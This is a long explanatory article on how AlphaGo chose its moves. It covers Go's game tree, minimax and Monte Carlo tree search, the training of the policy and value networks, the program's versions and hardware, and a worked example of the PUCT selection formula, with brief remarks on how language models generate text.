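# How AlphaGo searched for its moves, and what carries over to language models

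## Go as a search problem, and the programs before AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Before October 2015 no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start, and many researchers had thought this was at least a decade away. AlphaGo combined two older techniques. Neural networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a tree search, run again at every turn, used their output to look ahead. DeepMind later applied the combination to chess, and other researchers have tried parts of it on language models, the programs behind chatbots. How well a part works on language models depends on what it did in Go, and therefore on why Go was hard for computers.

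### The game and its tree

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a connected group with no empty point left beside it comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass. Under the rules AlphaGo used, players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround, and White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. Amateur ranks run from kyu, where lower numbers are stronger, up to dan, where higher numbers are stronger. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, and a difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one stone.

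Go has no hidden information and no element of chance, so in principle a computer could find the best move by examining every way the game might continue. These continuations form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again until the game ends. If every turn offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* turns, the tree contains about *b*^*d* lines of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts *b* at about 250 and *d* at about 150. That gives 250^150, or roughly 10^360, lines of play, compared with something like 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The paper's figures for chess, 35 moves and 80 turns, give about 10^123.

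These are loose estimates. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 moves per turn and 300 turns, which would multiply out to 10^690 games, yet it too quotes 10^360 for the total. The difference doesn't matter here, since no computer could list that many games in either case. The figure 10^170 is the number of positions that can stand on a board. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 (about 10^172) arrangements, and the rules forbid most of them. There are far fewer positions than games because many different orders of play reach the same position. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016), an article from the week of the Lee match, carries a correction that wrongly changes 10^170 from a count of positions to a count of games.

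### Minimax, and the short cut that chess allowed

The classical way to search such a tree is minimax. Suppose Black can play A or B, and the game ends with White's reply. After A, White chooses between an ending that Black wins by 9 points and one that Black loses by 3. After B, White chooses between endings that Black wins by 1 and by 2. A competent White picks the worse ending for Black in each case, so A is worth −3 to Black and B is worth +1. Black should therefore play B, even though the 9-point win is possible only after A. In a bigger tree, the program works backwards from the last moves in the same way, taking the minimum value wherever White moves and the maximum wherever Black does.

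A program can skip some of this work. If it has already found that B is worth +1, and then finds the reply to A that leaves Black at −3, it can drop A without looking at the other reply, because White would never let Black do better than −3 there. This technique, called alpha–beta pruning, lets a program search considerably deeper, but nowhere near the end of a chess game.

Chess programs therefore search only some number of moves ahead, and where the search stops they use a formula's estimate in place of the real result. Such formulas suit chess because its pieces have fairly stable values: a pawn counts one, a knight three, a queen nine. The formula adds these values to terms for other features of the position, and the total gives a usable guess at who is ahead. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a deep search and a hand-written evaluation of this kind.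 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the strongest chess programs still worked that way twenty years later, with evaluations that human experts had refined over decades.

Nobody managed to write such a formula for Go. All stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on where the others stand. Gaining territory often means accepting a worse strategic position elsewhere, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight a hundred moves later. Gelly and colleagues judged the best hand-written evaluations to be at a beginner's level. Strong players also find their own judgement hard to put into words, which made it harder for programmers to turn that judgement into rules. Miles Brundage, then an AI researcher at Arizona State University, told The Economist that Go professionals talk about general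 principles "or even intuition", whereas chess professionals can often explain exactly why they made a move.

Go's size was such an obstacle because Go programs had no good place to stop searching. Chess has about 10^123 lines, which is also far too many to enumerate, but a chess program could stop a few moves deep and still have a fair idea of who was winning. This makes it hard to accept as it stands the claim by Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, that from a technical perspective the only problem with Go is scale (*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, 2026). In its match with the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov (Silver et al., 2016). It chose those positions better and judged each one more accurately.

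### Monte Carlo Go

Before AlphaGo, the best approach was to judge positions without a formula. A finished Go board is easy to score, so a program can play a position out to the end many times, with random moves for both sides, and use the share of wins as its estimate. Each of these quick games is called a rollout, and "Monte Carlo" refers to averaging over random trials.

Gelly and colleagues offer two reasons why random play, surprisingly, reveals something about good play. A fixed player makes the same mistake every time it reaches the same position, while randomness spreads such errors out. Random games also distinguish positions where most sensible continuations win from those where only one narrow path does, which is useful against opponents who also make mistakes. Rollouts alone were enough for superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but they reached only weak amateur level in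 Go.

The small tree above shows why. A random White picks each reply half the time, so A averages +3 and B averages +1.5. The program therefore plays A, and a competent White answers with the reply that is worse for Black. Running more random games doesn't help, because the averages converge to +3 and +1.5, which still favor A.

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom joined the random games to a tree. The method in Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* starts by averaging results and shifts gradually towards minimax as the number of games grows. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods that followed, repeats one cycle thousands of times:

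1. Starting from the current position, walk down the tree built so far, at each step choosing the move with the best record, plus a bonus for moves that have had few tries.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, play a rollout to the end of the game.
3. Go back up the path and update the number of visits and the results at every position along it.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

One such pass is called a simulation. In the small tree, the search now also picks White's replies by how well they have done for White. The reply that leaves Black at −3 does well for White, so it gets more and more of the visits, and the average for A falls from +3 towards −3. Eventually it drops below the average for B, and the program switches to B. The average changes because the search stops giving White's bad reply equal weight, though the random games are played no better than before. Levente Kocsis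 and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that, with a large enough bonus for neglected moves, a search of this type settles on the best move if it runs for long enough. Gelly and colleagues add that this may take a very long time.

The effect on computer Go was quick. Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, won an online tournament on the small 9 × 9 board. On the full board, programs went from weak kyu grades to strong amateur dan in about six years. The better ones also used simple pattern-based models, fitted to the games of human experts, to narrow the tree to plausible moves and to make the rollouts more realistic than purely random play. Programs before AlphaGo were therefore already learning from human moves which branches to search, though in a much cruder way.

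Silver and colleagues compared the leading Go programs of 2015 in a tournament at five seconds per move. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and anchored the scale to Fan Hui's professional rating. KGS is an internet Go server that ranks its players.

| Player | Method | Rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | search methods older than MCTS | 5 kyu on KGS | 431 |
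| Pachi | MCTS, open source | 2 dan on KGS | 1,298 |
| Zen | MCTS, commercial | 6 dan on KGS | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | MCTS, commercial | 6 dan on KGS | 1,929 |
| Fan Hui | human | 2 dan professional | 2,908 |

The gap of almost 1,000 points would imply that Crazy Stone wins fewer than one game in 200 against Fan Hui. That is an extrapolation, since Fan Hui's rating is based on ten games, all against AlphaGo. Handicap games against other professionals also suggest a large gap. In March 2015, according to the American Go E-Journal, the Korean program DolBaram beat the veteran champion Cho Chikun with a four-stone head start. Cho won the event's other game, in which the computer had three stones.

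These programs had two well-known weaknesses. Their rollouts often misjudged positions, and their pattern models were too simple to rank moves well. AlphaGo used one neural network to evaluate positions and another to rank moves.

### Neural networks, and how language models write

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which for Go describe the state of each point on the board. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, then applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for every legal move. To train the network, a program works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the answer better or worse, moves all the weights a little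 in the better direction, and repeats this over millions of examples.

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. For Go, an example can be a position and the move a strong human chose there. The feedback is immediate and precise, but the network learns to predict human moves, including the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the program acts without being given answers, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. In Go, the only reward is a win or a loss, after some 75 moves by each side. A brilliant move in a lost game is penalized as much as the blunder that lost it, and this evens out only over a very large number of games. Working out which decisions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. In games, though, the program can play against itself (self-play) and produce as much experience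 as the hardware allows.

A language model is also a neural network, and its input is text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, a probability of coming next. After "Black moves first and White moves", "second" would get a high probability and "purple" almost none. The program picks a token, typically by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

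Most of the training is supervised but needs no hand labeling, because existing text already contains the right answer for each next token. Developers then add reinforcement learning, rewarding whole answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Like a Go network that suggests moves, the language model outputs a probability for each possible next step. But plain text generation has no search tree. The program writes one continuation without comparing it to others, and never goes back to revise a token based on what followed.

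### The versions of AlphaGo

"AlphaGo" is the name of several programs, and a claim that is true of one is often false of another. Their processors also matter when comparing them. CPUs are general-purpose chips, GPUs are graphics chips that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) and the 2016 paper report the results and hardware of the first four versions.

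- October 2015: AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui 5–0, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.
- March 2016: AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1, running on many machines with 48 TPUs.
- December 2016 to January 2017: AlphaGo Master won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. It needed one machine with 4 TPUs.
- October 2017: DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. On one machine with 4 TPUs it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a version with longer training beat Master 89–11.
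- December 2017: AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The journal version followed in 2018, which is why some accounts give that year.

Press reports from March 2016 give different hardware for the Lee match. The Economist reported 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reported 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Both pairs of numbers appear in the 2016 paper, which came out before the match. The smaller pair is the Fan Hui machine. The larger is the biggest set-up in a test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware, where it was only 28 Elo points stronger than the smaller one. The Economist most likely took its figures from that test. Reporters could hardly have known about the TPUs, because Google kept them secret until 18 May 2016, when Jouppi (2016) announced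 them in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* and disclosed that they had powered AlphaGo in Seoul. The 48 TPUs replaced the GPUs. AlphaGo Lee still used rollouts, which had run on CPUs in the earlier version, so it presumably needed many CPUs too, and The Economist's CPU count could be close to the truth.

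## The policy and value networks

DeepMind trained four components for AlphaGo. All the training took place before the matches, and the weights stayed fixed during play. The 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues covers the version that beat Fan Hui, which had these parts:

| Component | What it learned from | What it outputs | Its job during a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28.4 million positions from human games | a probability for each legal move | suggesting moves to the search |
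| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | the same, less accurately but 1,500 times faster | playing quick games to the end |
| Self-play policy | 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself | a probability for each legal move | none |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | an estimate of who will win | judging positions |

The self-play policy was the strongest player of the three policies, yet DeepMind used it only to produce training data for the value network.

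### The imitation policy

DeepMind trained this policy network to guess what a strong human would play. Its input has 48 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board. Some record whether the point is empty or whose stone is there, and how many turns ago that stone was played. Others give facts a program can work out from the rules, such as how many empty points a group has beside it, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a ladder (a chase in which the fleeing group never has more than two empty points beside it). This hand-coded knowledge helped only a little. The network predicted 57.0% of human moves with all the inputs and 55.7% with just the board and the recent moves.

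The network is convolutional, a design that had recently transformed image recognition. It uses filters, small grids of weights that the program slides across the board, computing the same weighted sum around every point. When the network learns a shape in one part of the board, it can therefore recognize that shape elsewhere. The first layer has 192 filters covering 5 × 5 points each, and each of the next eleven layers has 192 filters covering 3 × 3. Every layer widens the area that can influence a point, so after twelve layers a point's score can depend on stones up to 13 lines away. A last layer produces one score per point.

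These layer sizes imply about 3.9 million weights. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economist's analysis of game programs, contrasts this with the 50 million parameters of Bonanza, a shogi program, even though shogi has far fewer possible positions than Go.

The network turns scores into probabilities using softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

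The training data came from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players whom it ranked 6 to 9 dan. DeepMind kept a million of the 29.4 million positions for testing. For each remaining position *s*, in which a human had played move *a*, the training program changed the weights σ according to

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The right-hand side is the direction in which the (log) probability of the human's move rises fastest. Its effect on the scores is simple. The score of the human's move goes up in proportion to the probability the network had *not* given it, and the score of every other move goes down in proportion to the probability the network had given that one. If the network already gave the human's move 90%, little changes, and if it gave the move 5%, the correction is large. Who won the game plays no part. The training ran for 340 million steps and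 took three weeks on 50 GPUs.

Silver and colleagues compare their 57.0% with 44.4%, the best result from other research groups when they submitted the paper. This comparison makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, because *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) had already reported 55% with a 12-layer network. Its four authors later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, so their result doesn't count as another group's.

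Many positions have several good moves, so a network that scores 57% may still have played good moves in some of the other 43% of positions. Maddison and colleagues gave the same test to one of their own team, a 6-dan amateur, who predicted about 52% of the moves (on a small sample, with a margin of error of almost six points). The expert's move was among their network's top ten guesses 94% of the time. For AlphaGo's network, *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* gives a figure of almost 90% for the top five. Top-five accuracy is more useful for a search than top-one accuracy, because a search can examine five moves but not 250.

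Small gains in accuracy also made a large difference to playing strength. Maddison and colleagues had networks of several sizes play GnuGo, the old search program, simply choosing their most probable move each time:

| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
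| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Silver and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested the complete AlphaGo with networks of 128 to 384 filters per layer. Bigger networks predicted better but took longer per position, so the search could cover fewer positions in the same time. The match version used 192 filters.

### The rollout policy

The imitation policy takes 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a single rollout of 150 moves would take nearly half a second. DeepMind therefore trained a much simpler model, also on human moves, to play the rollouts.

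This model compares each possible move with a long list of small patterns, such as the arrangement of stones on the 3 × 3 points around it or the shape around the opponent's last move. It has no stack of layers, only one learned weight per pattern. For each move, it adds up the weights of the matching patterns, then applies softmax to the totals. It chooses a move in 2 microseconds, 1,500 times faster than the large network, and predicts 24.2% of human moves. Crazy Stone's pattern model, which helped choose branches in the tree, had reached 35%, so DeepMind gave up a lot of accuracy for speed. Each processor thread could play about 1,000 complete games per second, or three in the time the large network takes to evaluate one position.

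### The self-play policy

Since the imitation policy also reproduces human mistakes, DeepMind copied it and trained the copy further on the results of its own games. The copy played these games without search, drawing each move at random according to its probabilities.

Let *z* be +1 if the current version won the game and −1 if it lost. For every position *s* in which it played a move *a*, the training program then changed the weights, now written ρ, according to

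Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

This is the imitation formula multiplied by *z*. After a win, the program makes all of the network's own moves more likely, as it earlier did with the human's moves. After a loss, the sign flips and it makes them all less likely. This method, REINFORCE, is a policy gradient method.

This crude rule improves play because it follows from the goal of maximizing the average result. That average is the sum, over all possible games, of each game's probability times *z*, and changing the weights changes only the probabilities. The derivative of a probability P is P times the derivative of log P, so the best direction to change the weights is the average, over games the network plays, of *z* times the derivative of log P. A game's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each move. The terms for the opponent's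 moves drop out because the opponent's weights are fixed. The remaining terms give the formula above, summed over the game.

Averaging over many games separates good moves from bad ones. Suppose the network reaches the same position in 100 games, plays A in 60 and B in 40, and wins 30 of the A games and 24 of the B games. The 30 upward and 30 downward updates to A's probability cancel, while B gets 24 upward and 16 downward. The network therefore shifts towards B, even though some of the B games were lost through blunders 50 moves later. In a real game nearly every position is new, so the updates have to cancel across similar positions. According to Zhuoran Yang's lecture notes *AlphaGo*, this rough credit assignment worked because the network started from a strong imitation of humans.

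DeepMind ran 10,000 rounds of 128 games, 1.28 million in all, in one day on 50 GPUs. In each round the network played a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, and every 500 rounds the current version joined the pool of opponents. If the network had always played its latest version, it could have learned tricks that beat only that opponent.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a further refinement. DeepMind ran the training twice, and the second time replaced *z* with *z* − *v*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) is the value network's estimate for the position on the same scale from −1 to +1. If the value network estimates a 90% chance of winning, *v* is +0.8, so a win multiplies the update by only 0.2, while a loss multiplies it by −1.8. Surprising results therefore change the weights much more than expected ones do. Subtracting *v*(*s*) makes the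 estimate of the update's direction less noisy without changing its average, and the resulting player was slightly stronger.

The final self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi, an open-source MCTS program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The training method also worked for Wu and colleagues in Taiwan, who built their own version. Their imitation policy predicted 56% of moves on KGS and 52% in professional game records, and after one round of self-play training it won 70% of its games against Pachi.

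Silver and colleagues give an 11% win rate against Pachi as the previous state of the art. The figure comes from the 2014 network of Maddison and colleagues, which won 11.0% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts per move. Dean, Wu and colleagues, and Plaat (2026), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, all misattribute it to AlphaGo's imitation policy, which would make the improvement from self-play to 85% enormous. The confusion is understandable, since the 2014 network was also an imitation policy trained on KGS games.

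Silver and colleagues don't report the AlphaGo imitation policy's score against Pachi, but it was almost certainly much higher than the 11% that earlier supervised networks scored. The self-play policy won 85% of its games against Pachi and more than 80% against the imitation policy. On the Elo model, if the imitation policy had scored only 11% against Pachi, the self-play policy should have beaten it about 98% of the time, and "more than 80%" would be a strange way to report that. If the true figure was close to 80%, the imitation policy would have won about 59% of its games against Pachi. In the paper's five-second tournament, the imitation policy playing without search was also rated higher than Pachi, at 1,517 to 1,298. Self-play thus seems to have improved a network that could already beat Pachi more often than not.

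### The value network

The value network takes the same 48 numbers per point as input, plus one that shows whether Black or White is to move. The color matters because White gets 7.5 extra points added to their score. The network outputs a single number between −1 and +1, where +0.4 means the player to move has a 70% chance of winning.

Ideally this number would be the result under perfect play, but nobody knows that result for most Go positions. DeepMind settled for a question it could answer with data: if the self-play policy took over both sides from here, how often would the player to move win? The training program takes a position *s* from a self-play game with result *z* and changes the weights θ according to

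Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) × ∂v(s) / ∂θ

Each update moves the value network's estimate toward the game's actual result, in proportion to the error, as in ordinary least-squares regression. A single result is a noisy label, since a position with a 70% chance of winning still ends in a loss three times in ten. But the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average result, so over many similar positions the network's estimate should settle near the right value.

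DeepMind first trained the value network on every position of the human games from KGS. Neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone, and all the positions in a game share the same result. The 29.4 million positions therefore came with only 160,000 independent results, each repeated about 180 times. The network reduced its error by memorizing which game a position belonged to and how that game ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Judging by the paper's charts, this error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the result, so predicting an even game for every position would score 0.5.

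For the second attempt, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. In each game, the imitation policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one move completely at random, and the self-play policy then played both sides to the end. The position straight after the random move went into the training set, together with the game's result. The imitation policy and the random move gave the positions variety, and they didn't distort the label, because the self-play policy made every later move.

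Trained on this set for a week on 50 GPUs, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The number of positions was almost the same as before, but there were now 30 million game results instead of 160,000, so memorizing one result didn't help the network predict the result for any other position in the set. The gap between the two errors shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The fall in error on new positions, from 0.37 to 0.234, is harder to interpret because the first test used human games and the second used self-play games, which may differ in how predictable they are.

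Silver and colleagues also compared the value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games, using either one output of the value network or the average result of 100 rollouts for each position. The value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts in which the self-play policy chose every move, and it used 15,000 times less computation. This is about the expected factor, since 100 games of 150 moves require 15,000 evaluations of the large network, while the value network requires one.

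The value network's estimates apply only to the rules it was trained on, including 7.5 points of compensation for White. Many servers and tournaments use 6.5. Wu and colleagues found that this difference would change the winner in fewer than 1% of their 6.5-point games, but it did matter in a loss by the Japanese program DeepZenGo to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Their own value network estimates the chance of winning for a range of compensation points. They generated its 30 million training games in three weeks on four consumer graphics cards.

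### Why the weaker player guided the search

During a match, the search allocates its simulations using a prior, which is a probability assigned to each move before looking ahead. AlphaGo was stronger when this prior came from the imitation policy than when it came from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy beat the imitation policy in more than four games out of five.

Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. The two kinds of training do push in these directions. Where strong players disagree, the imitation policy minimizes its error by matching how often they play each move, so its output shows which moves experts consider playable. The self-play update doesn't preserve a second choice, because it keeps moving probability from move A to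 move B as long as B wins slightly more often.

This concentration is an advantage for a network that plays without search. When the network serves as a prior, the search makes the final choice and can correct the network's ranking, provided that it examines the right move. Suppose the best move is the network's second choice. An imitation policy that gives the top three moves 45%, 30% and 15% will send plenty of simulations to it, while a self-play policy that gives them 96%, 2% and 1% may send very few.

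This explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues don't report an experiment that isolates it. One such experiment would flatten the self-play policy's probabilities until they were as spread out as the imitation policy's, then check whether the difference in strength disappeared. Another possible explanation is that the self-play policy, which had played only versions of itself, gave too little weight to replies that other opponents would play. Plaat finds it surprising that the weaker network did better and thinks the reasons need more study.

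AlphaGo was stronger with a value network based on the self-play policy than with one that estimated results under the imitation policy's play. A value network has to estimate who will win if both sides play well from a given position, and the self-play policy's games are better evidence of that because it was the stronger player.

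## How AlphaGo chose a move

On each turn, AlphaGo grew a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time, until its time for the move ran out. The imitation policy supplied the priors, and the value network and rollouts supplied the evaluations. Silver and colleagues divide each simulation into four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

### One simulation

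Selection is the walk from the current position down through the part of the tree that already exists. At every position on the way, the program computes a score for each legal move *a* and follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that went through move *a*. It runs from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win) for the player whose turn it is.
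- P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- N(a) is the move's visit count.
- N is the sum of the visit counts of all moves from this position.
- c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. It was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

Everything after the plus sign is the bonus. Each visit to move *a* raises 1 + N(a), which shrinks the move's bonus, while visits to other moves raise √N and slowly increase it again. For example, a move with a prior of 1% and no visits, in a position that has had 100, gets a bonus of 5 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.5, equivalent to 25 percentage points of win chance. If ten of the 100 visits had gone to this move, its bonus would be below 0.05, and any further visits would depend mainly on its average.

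As in earlier MCTS programs, the same rule picks the opponent's replies, with Q measured from the opponent's side. The search has no preset depth. It can follow a long, narrow line in a ladder and spread over many candidate moves elsewhere.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, discusses using the value network instead of priors to rank moves. The program would run the value network on the position after every legal move and prefer the moves that scored best. That takes up to 361 evaluations for each position, whereas the policy network ranks all the moves in one.

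Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo's selection formula a variant of PUCT and cite a 2011 paper by Christopher Rosin. After DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's formula in the same way, a contributor to the Computer-go mailing list pointed out that Rosin's formula is called PUCB and uses the priors differently. So the guarantees that mathematicians proved for older selection formulas don't automatically apply to AlphaGo's.

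When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the next step is expansion. Earlier programs typically added a position to the tree on the first visit. AlphaGo waited until a move had received more than 40 visits, then added the position after that move and ran the policy network on it once to get a prior for every reply. It waited because the policy network was too slow to process every position that the simulations reached. The program adjusted the threshold during play so that it added new positions at about the rate the GPUs could process them.

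AlphaGo also adjusted the priors with a constant of 0.67, which Silver and colleagues call a softmax temperature. They don't give the formula, and its two natural readings have opposite effects. In the usual convention, the program divides the network's scores by the temperature, so a value below 1 exaggerates the differences between moves. With priors of 60%, 30% and 10%, the 10% move would drop to about 5%. But Silver and colleagues write the constant as a superscript on the probabilities. If the superscript is an exponent, the differences shrink and the same move rises to about 16%. This second reading fits better with their view that the search benefits from a varied set of candidates.

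The third step, evaluation, estimates who is winning at the edge of the tree. AlphaGo combined two estimates:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here *v* is the value network's output for the position, *z* is the result of one rollout from it (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the rollout. DeepMind used λ = 0.5, and AlphaGo played better with this mix than with either estimate alone. If the value network gives +0.4, a 70% chance of winning, and the rollout ends in a loss, then V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. If the rollout ends in a win, V is +0.7. A single rollout changes V a great deal, so only the average over many simulations is informative.

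The program runs the value network only once per position and stores the estimate, but it plays a new rollout each time a simulation reaches the position. A position at the edge of the tree can collect dozens of rollouts before the program expands it. The fast policy that plays the rollouts is weak, but it can reuse some of the search's results. As a simulation moves down the tree, the program stores the most probable move at each step together with the pattern of stones around it. When the same pattern turns up in a rollout, the fast policy usually plays the stored move.

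The last step, backup, goes back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new result in its average. If a move had nine visits with an average of +0.20 and the new evaluation is −0.30, its average becomes (9 × 0.20 − 0.30) / 10 = +0.15. The sign of the result flips at every level because a good result for Black is bad for White. The next simulation starts from the top with the updated numbers.

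### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three possible moves, and the policy network gives the favorite a prior of 0.6, the alternative 0.3 and the long shot 0.1. This ranking is backwards, because every simulation through the favorite returns a win chance of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for the alternative and 0.70 for the long shot. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses win chances from 0 to 1 instead of AlphaGo's scale, sets *c* to 1, and gives untried moves an average of 0.5. Ties go to the move with the higher prior.

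The favorite gets the first two simulations and the alternative gets the third. After nine, the favorite has six visits, the alternative has three, and the long shot has none. Since √9 = 3, the scores are:

- favorite: 0.50 + 0.6 × 3 / 7 = 0.757
- alternative: 0.55 + 0.3 × 3 / 4 = 0.775
- long shot: 0.50 + 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.800

The tenth simulation therefore tries the long shot and finds that it wins 70% of the time. Its score rises to 0.858, and it gets the next two simulations as well. After that its bonus has shrunk enough for the other two to get another turn. The visits develop like this:

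| Simulations | Favorite (prior 0.6, wins 50%) | Alternative (prior 0.3, wins 55%) | Long shot (prior 0.1, wins 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 100 | 27 | 17 | 56 |
| 1,000 | about 90 | about 60 | about 850 |

The search follows the prior at first and the evaluations later, and the formula shows how quickly this shift happens. In a long search, the program keeps choosing the move with the highest score, so the scores of the three moves stay close together. The long shot's bonus is tiny by then, so all three scores are near 0.70. To reach 0.70, the favorite needs a bonus of 0.20, so 0.6 × √N / (1 + N(a)) must be about 0.20, and its visit count must be about 3√N. The same calculation gives the alternative about 2√N. The two weaker moves together get about 5√N visits, which is half of the total at 100 simulations but only 5% at 10,000.

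AlphaGo's constant gave the priors more weight than this example does. Its evaluations ran from −1 to +1, twice the width of the scale of win chances, so its constant of 5 corresponds to 2.5 on that scale. With that value, the long shot would overtake the favorite after roughly 260 simulations instead of about 40.

A very low prior can delay the correction much longer. If the long shot's prior were 0.001 and nothing else changed, it would get its first visit only after about 3,200 simulations. It would then get nearly all the later visits, but a search that stopped at 3,000 simulations would never have tried it. The same formula applies to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which had a prior of about one in 10,000.

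Real evaluations don't stay steady as they do in this example. As the tree under a move grows, the search may find a strong reply, which lowers the move's average, as happened to move A in the small tree with two moves. This corrects a misjudgment of the current position only if the positions further down are easier to judge.

### Why the most-visited move

When the time was up, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits from the current position, which was sometimes not the move with the highest average. In the blog post *AlphaGo*, which announced the program in January 2016, Silver and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote that it chooses the move "most successful in simulation", which sounds like the move with the highest average.

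The move with the highest average may have very little evidence behind it. For example, if a move has had one visit, in which the value network rated the position even and the rollout ended in a win, its average is +0.5, equivalent to a 75% win chance. If another move has averaged a 60% win chance over 500 visits, choosing by average would favor the first move because of one lucky rollout. AlphaGo chose by visit count because, according to the paper, it is less sensitive to such outliers. A move with a high prior gets some visits whatever its results, but it can collect most of the visits in a long search only if its average stays high.

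Choosing the most-visited move can be a mistake when the search is short. After ten simulations in the example, the favorite has the most visits but is the worst of the three moves, while the long shot has the highest average and is the best. AlphaGo handled such cases by searching longer whenever the most-visited move did not have the highest average. With more time, either the average of the less-visited move falls or its visit count catches up.

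DeepMind didn't invent the rule. In 2008 the Go program Mango, built at Maastricht University, already played its most-visited move.

AlphaGo also reused part of its search on the next turn. Once both players had moved, the new position was often already in the tree. The program made that position the new starting point, kept everything below it, including the statistics, and discarded the rest. The program in Jang's explanation starts a new tree every turn, which is simpler to code but throws away the earlier work. AlphaGo kept searching while its opponent was thinking, and it used most of its time in the middle of the game. It resigned when even its best move had an average below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

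The visit counts also give the program's predicted line of play, called the principal variation, which follows the most-visited move at each level. In an informal game against AlphaGo, Fan Hui played a different reply from the one the program predicted, but in the commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted reply.

### Many threads on one tree

The simulations described so far run one after another. If AlphaGo worked this way and waited for its networks in every simulation, its CPUs would be idle most of the time, because a rollout takes about one millisecond on a CPU, while the policy network that AlphaGo used in its matches takes 4.8 milliseconds per position on a GPU.

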